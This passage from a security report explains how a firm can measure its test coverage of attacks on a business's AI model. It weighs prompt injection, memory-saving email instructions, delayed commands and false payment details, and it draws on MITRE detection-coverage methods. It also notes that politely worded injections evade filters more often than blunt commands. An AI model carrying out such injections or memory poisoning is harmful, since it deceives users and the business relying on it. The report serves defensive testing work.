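| Attack | Likelihood | Harm | Weight | Passed a recent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual escalation | 3 | 2 | 6 | Yes |
| Several branches | 1 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Split among sessions | 1 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Document that biases a chat | 1 | 2 | 2 | No |
| Email with an instruction to save | 2 | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| Delayed command | 2 | 3 | 6 | No |
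| False bank account number | 3 | 3 | 9 | No |
| Link that promotes a brand | 3 | 1 | 3 | Yes |

Weighted coverage is 15 out of 36, or 42%, which is close to the unweighted 37.5%. The weights matter more for deciding what to do next. If payment confirmation passed a test, weighted coverage would rise to 67%. Solving both branching and splitting would be far more expensive and would raise it only to 53%.

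The likelihood column is the weak point because there are few field measurements of attacks on assistants. Microsoft's count of promotional links is one, but the other likelihood scores would be guesses. For ordinary attacks, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense publishes Sightings data on the attacker behaviour that defenders have observed. Averaging the scores can also hide an attack that is rare but very harmful, so the firm might add a rule that every attack with a harm score of 3 must be tested.

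### Variants that a control misses

A control can stop one version of an attack and miss another. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) explains how MITRE now tries to measure this for ATT&CK. Security teams often mark covered techniques green on a chart, but two organisations can both show green for the same technique and have very different defences.

In Feffer's example, an attacker makes Windows run a program on a schedule. The attacker can do this with PowerShell, a command-line tool, a task definition file or an edit to the Registry. MITRE calls each distinct way of carrying out a technique an implementation. If a technique has eight known implementations and a team's rules detect two, the team has 2/8 implementation coverage.

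MITRE also scores a detection's robustness (how hard it is to evade) and precision (how well it separates attacks from normal activity). A rule that looks for one file name is precise but not robust, because the attacker can rename the file. MITRE's new Detection Coverage Calculator calculates all three measures from a team's detection rules.

MITRE has tried the approach in two case studies. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* examined 144 detection rules for Windows security logs and found that their ATT&CK labels didn't show how deep or how good the coverage was. *What Volt Typhoon Behavior Reveals*, which concerns a Chinese state-backed group that has broken into American infrastructure, found that high technique coverage can hide gaps in implementation coverage, robustness and precision. Precision is especially hard to achieve against Volt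 Typhoon because the group mostly uses tools that are already on its victims' computers and that administrators use every day.

The calculator works on Windows records, so the bakery's firm would have to list its own implementations. For example, the email with an instruction to save passed in November. The same instruction could also arrive in a document or a web page, and either the memory tool or the end-of-session program could save it, which makes six implementations. The save block controls only the memory tool, so it covers three of the six, and the text filter is the only protection against the rest.

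The November test missed this because the engineers inspected the memory straight after the assistant's reply, before the end-of-session program had run. If they repeat the test and wait for that program to finish, as the two-phase method requires, they may find the instruction in memory. Tested coverage would then drop to 2 of 8.

The same attack can also be worded in different ways. Filters such as PromptArmor catch blunt commands much more often than polite false statements, so a team that tests its filter only with commands will overestimate how well it works. Nobody can test every wording, but including a few polite versions in each test would reveal this weakness.

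### Attacks missing from the list

A coverage count can't include an attack that nobody has listed. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) criticises ATLAS for relying on documented attacks instead of anticipating new ones, and finds gaps in its treatment of harmful content, attacks through images or sound, and the coordination of agents. Cisco was presenting its own framework, and ATLAS has since added a good deal about agents, but the criticism applies to any catalogue limited to documented attacks. Research classifications have the same limit. For example, FARMA forged memory records through a route that Dash and colleagues had excluded.

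A catalogue can also list an attack but leave its defences blank, as MITRE D3FEND still did for AI Agent Context Poisoning in September 2026. The blank means only that nobody has filled it in yet, and the page includes a request for contributions.

Even with a complete list, 100% coverage may be the wrong target. Virkud and colleagues found that 53 of ATT&CK's 191 techniques had no rule in any of the three products. Rules for some would have set off too many false alarms, some took place outside the monitored computers, and detecting others required knowledge of the customer's business. Splitting a harmful aim among unconnected accounts may be similar for the bakery's firm. Recording that row as a risk the firm has accepted would be more honest than filling it with a weak control.

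A buyer also can't safely compare two firms' counts, even if both use the same catalogue. Virkud and colleagues looked at 37 threats, such as particular pieces of malware, that at least two sets of rules were meant to detect. The vendors often gave the same behaviour different ATT&CK labels, which the researchers considered equally valid. In a study by Iyer and colleagues, two people independently labelled 115 attacks and chose the same cell of the grid 86% of the time.

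The firm can find some unlisted attacks by giving its red team time to work without the table. Any successful attack that fits no row becomes a new row. If the team found two such attacks, tested coverage would fall from 3 of 8 to 3 of 10, although the assistant would be no less safe than before.
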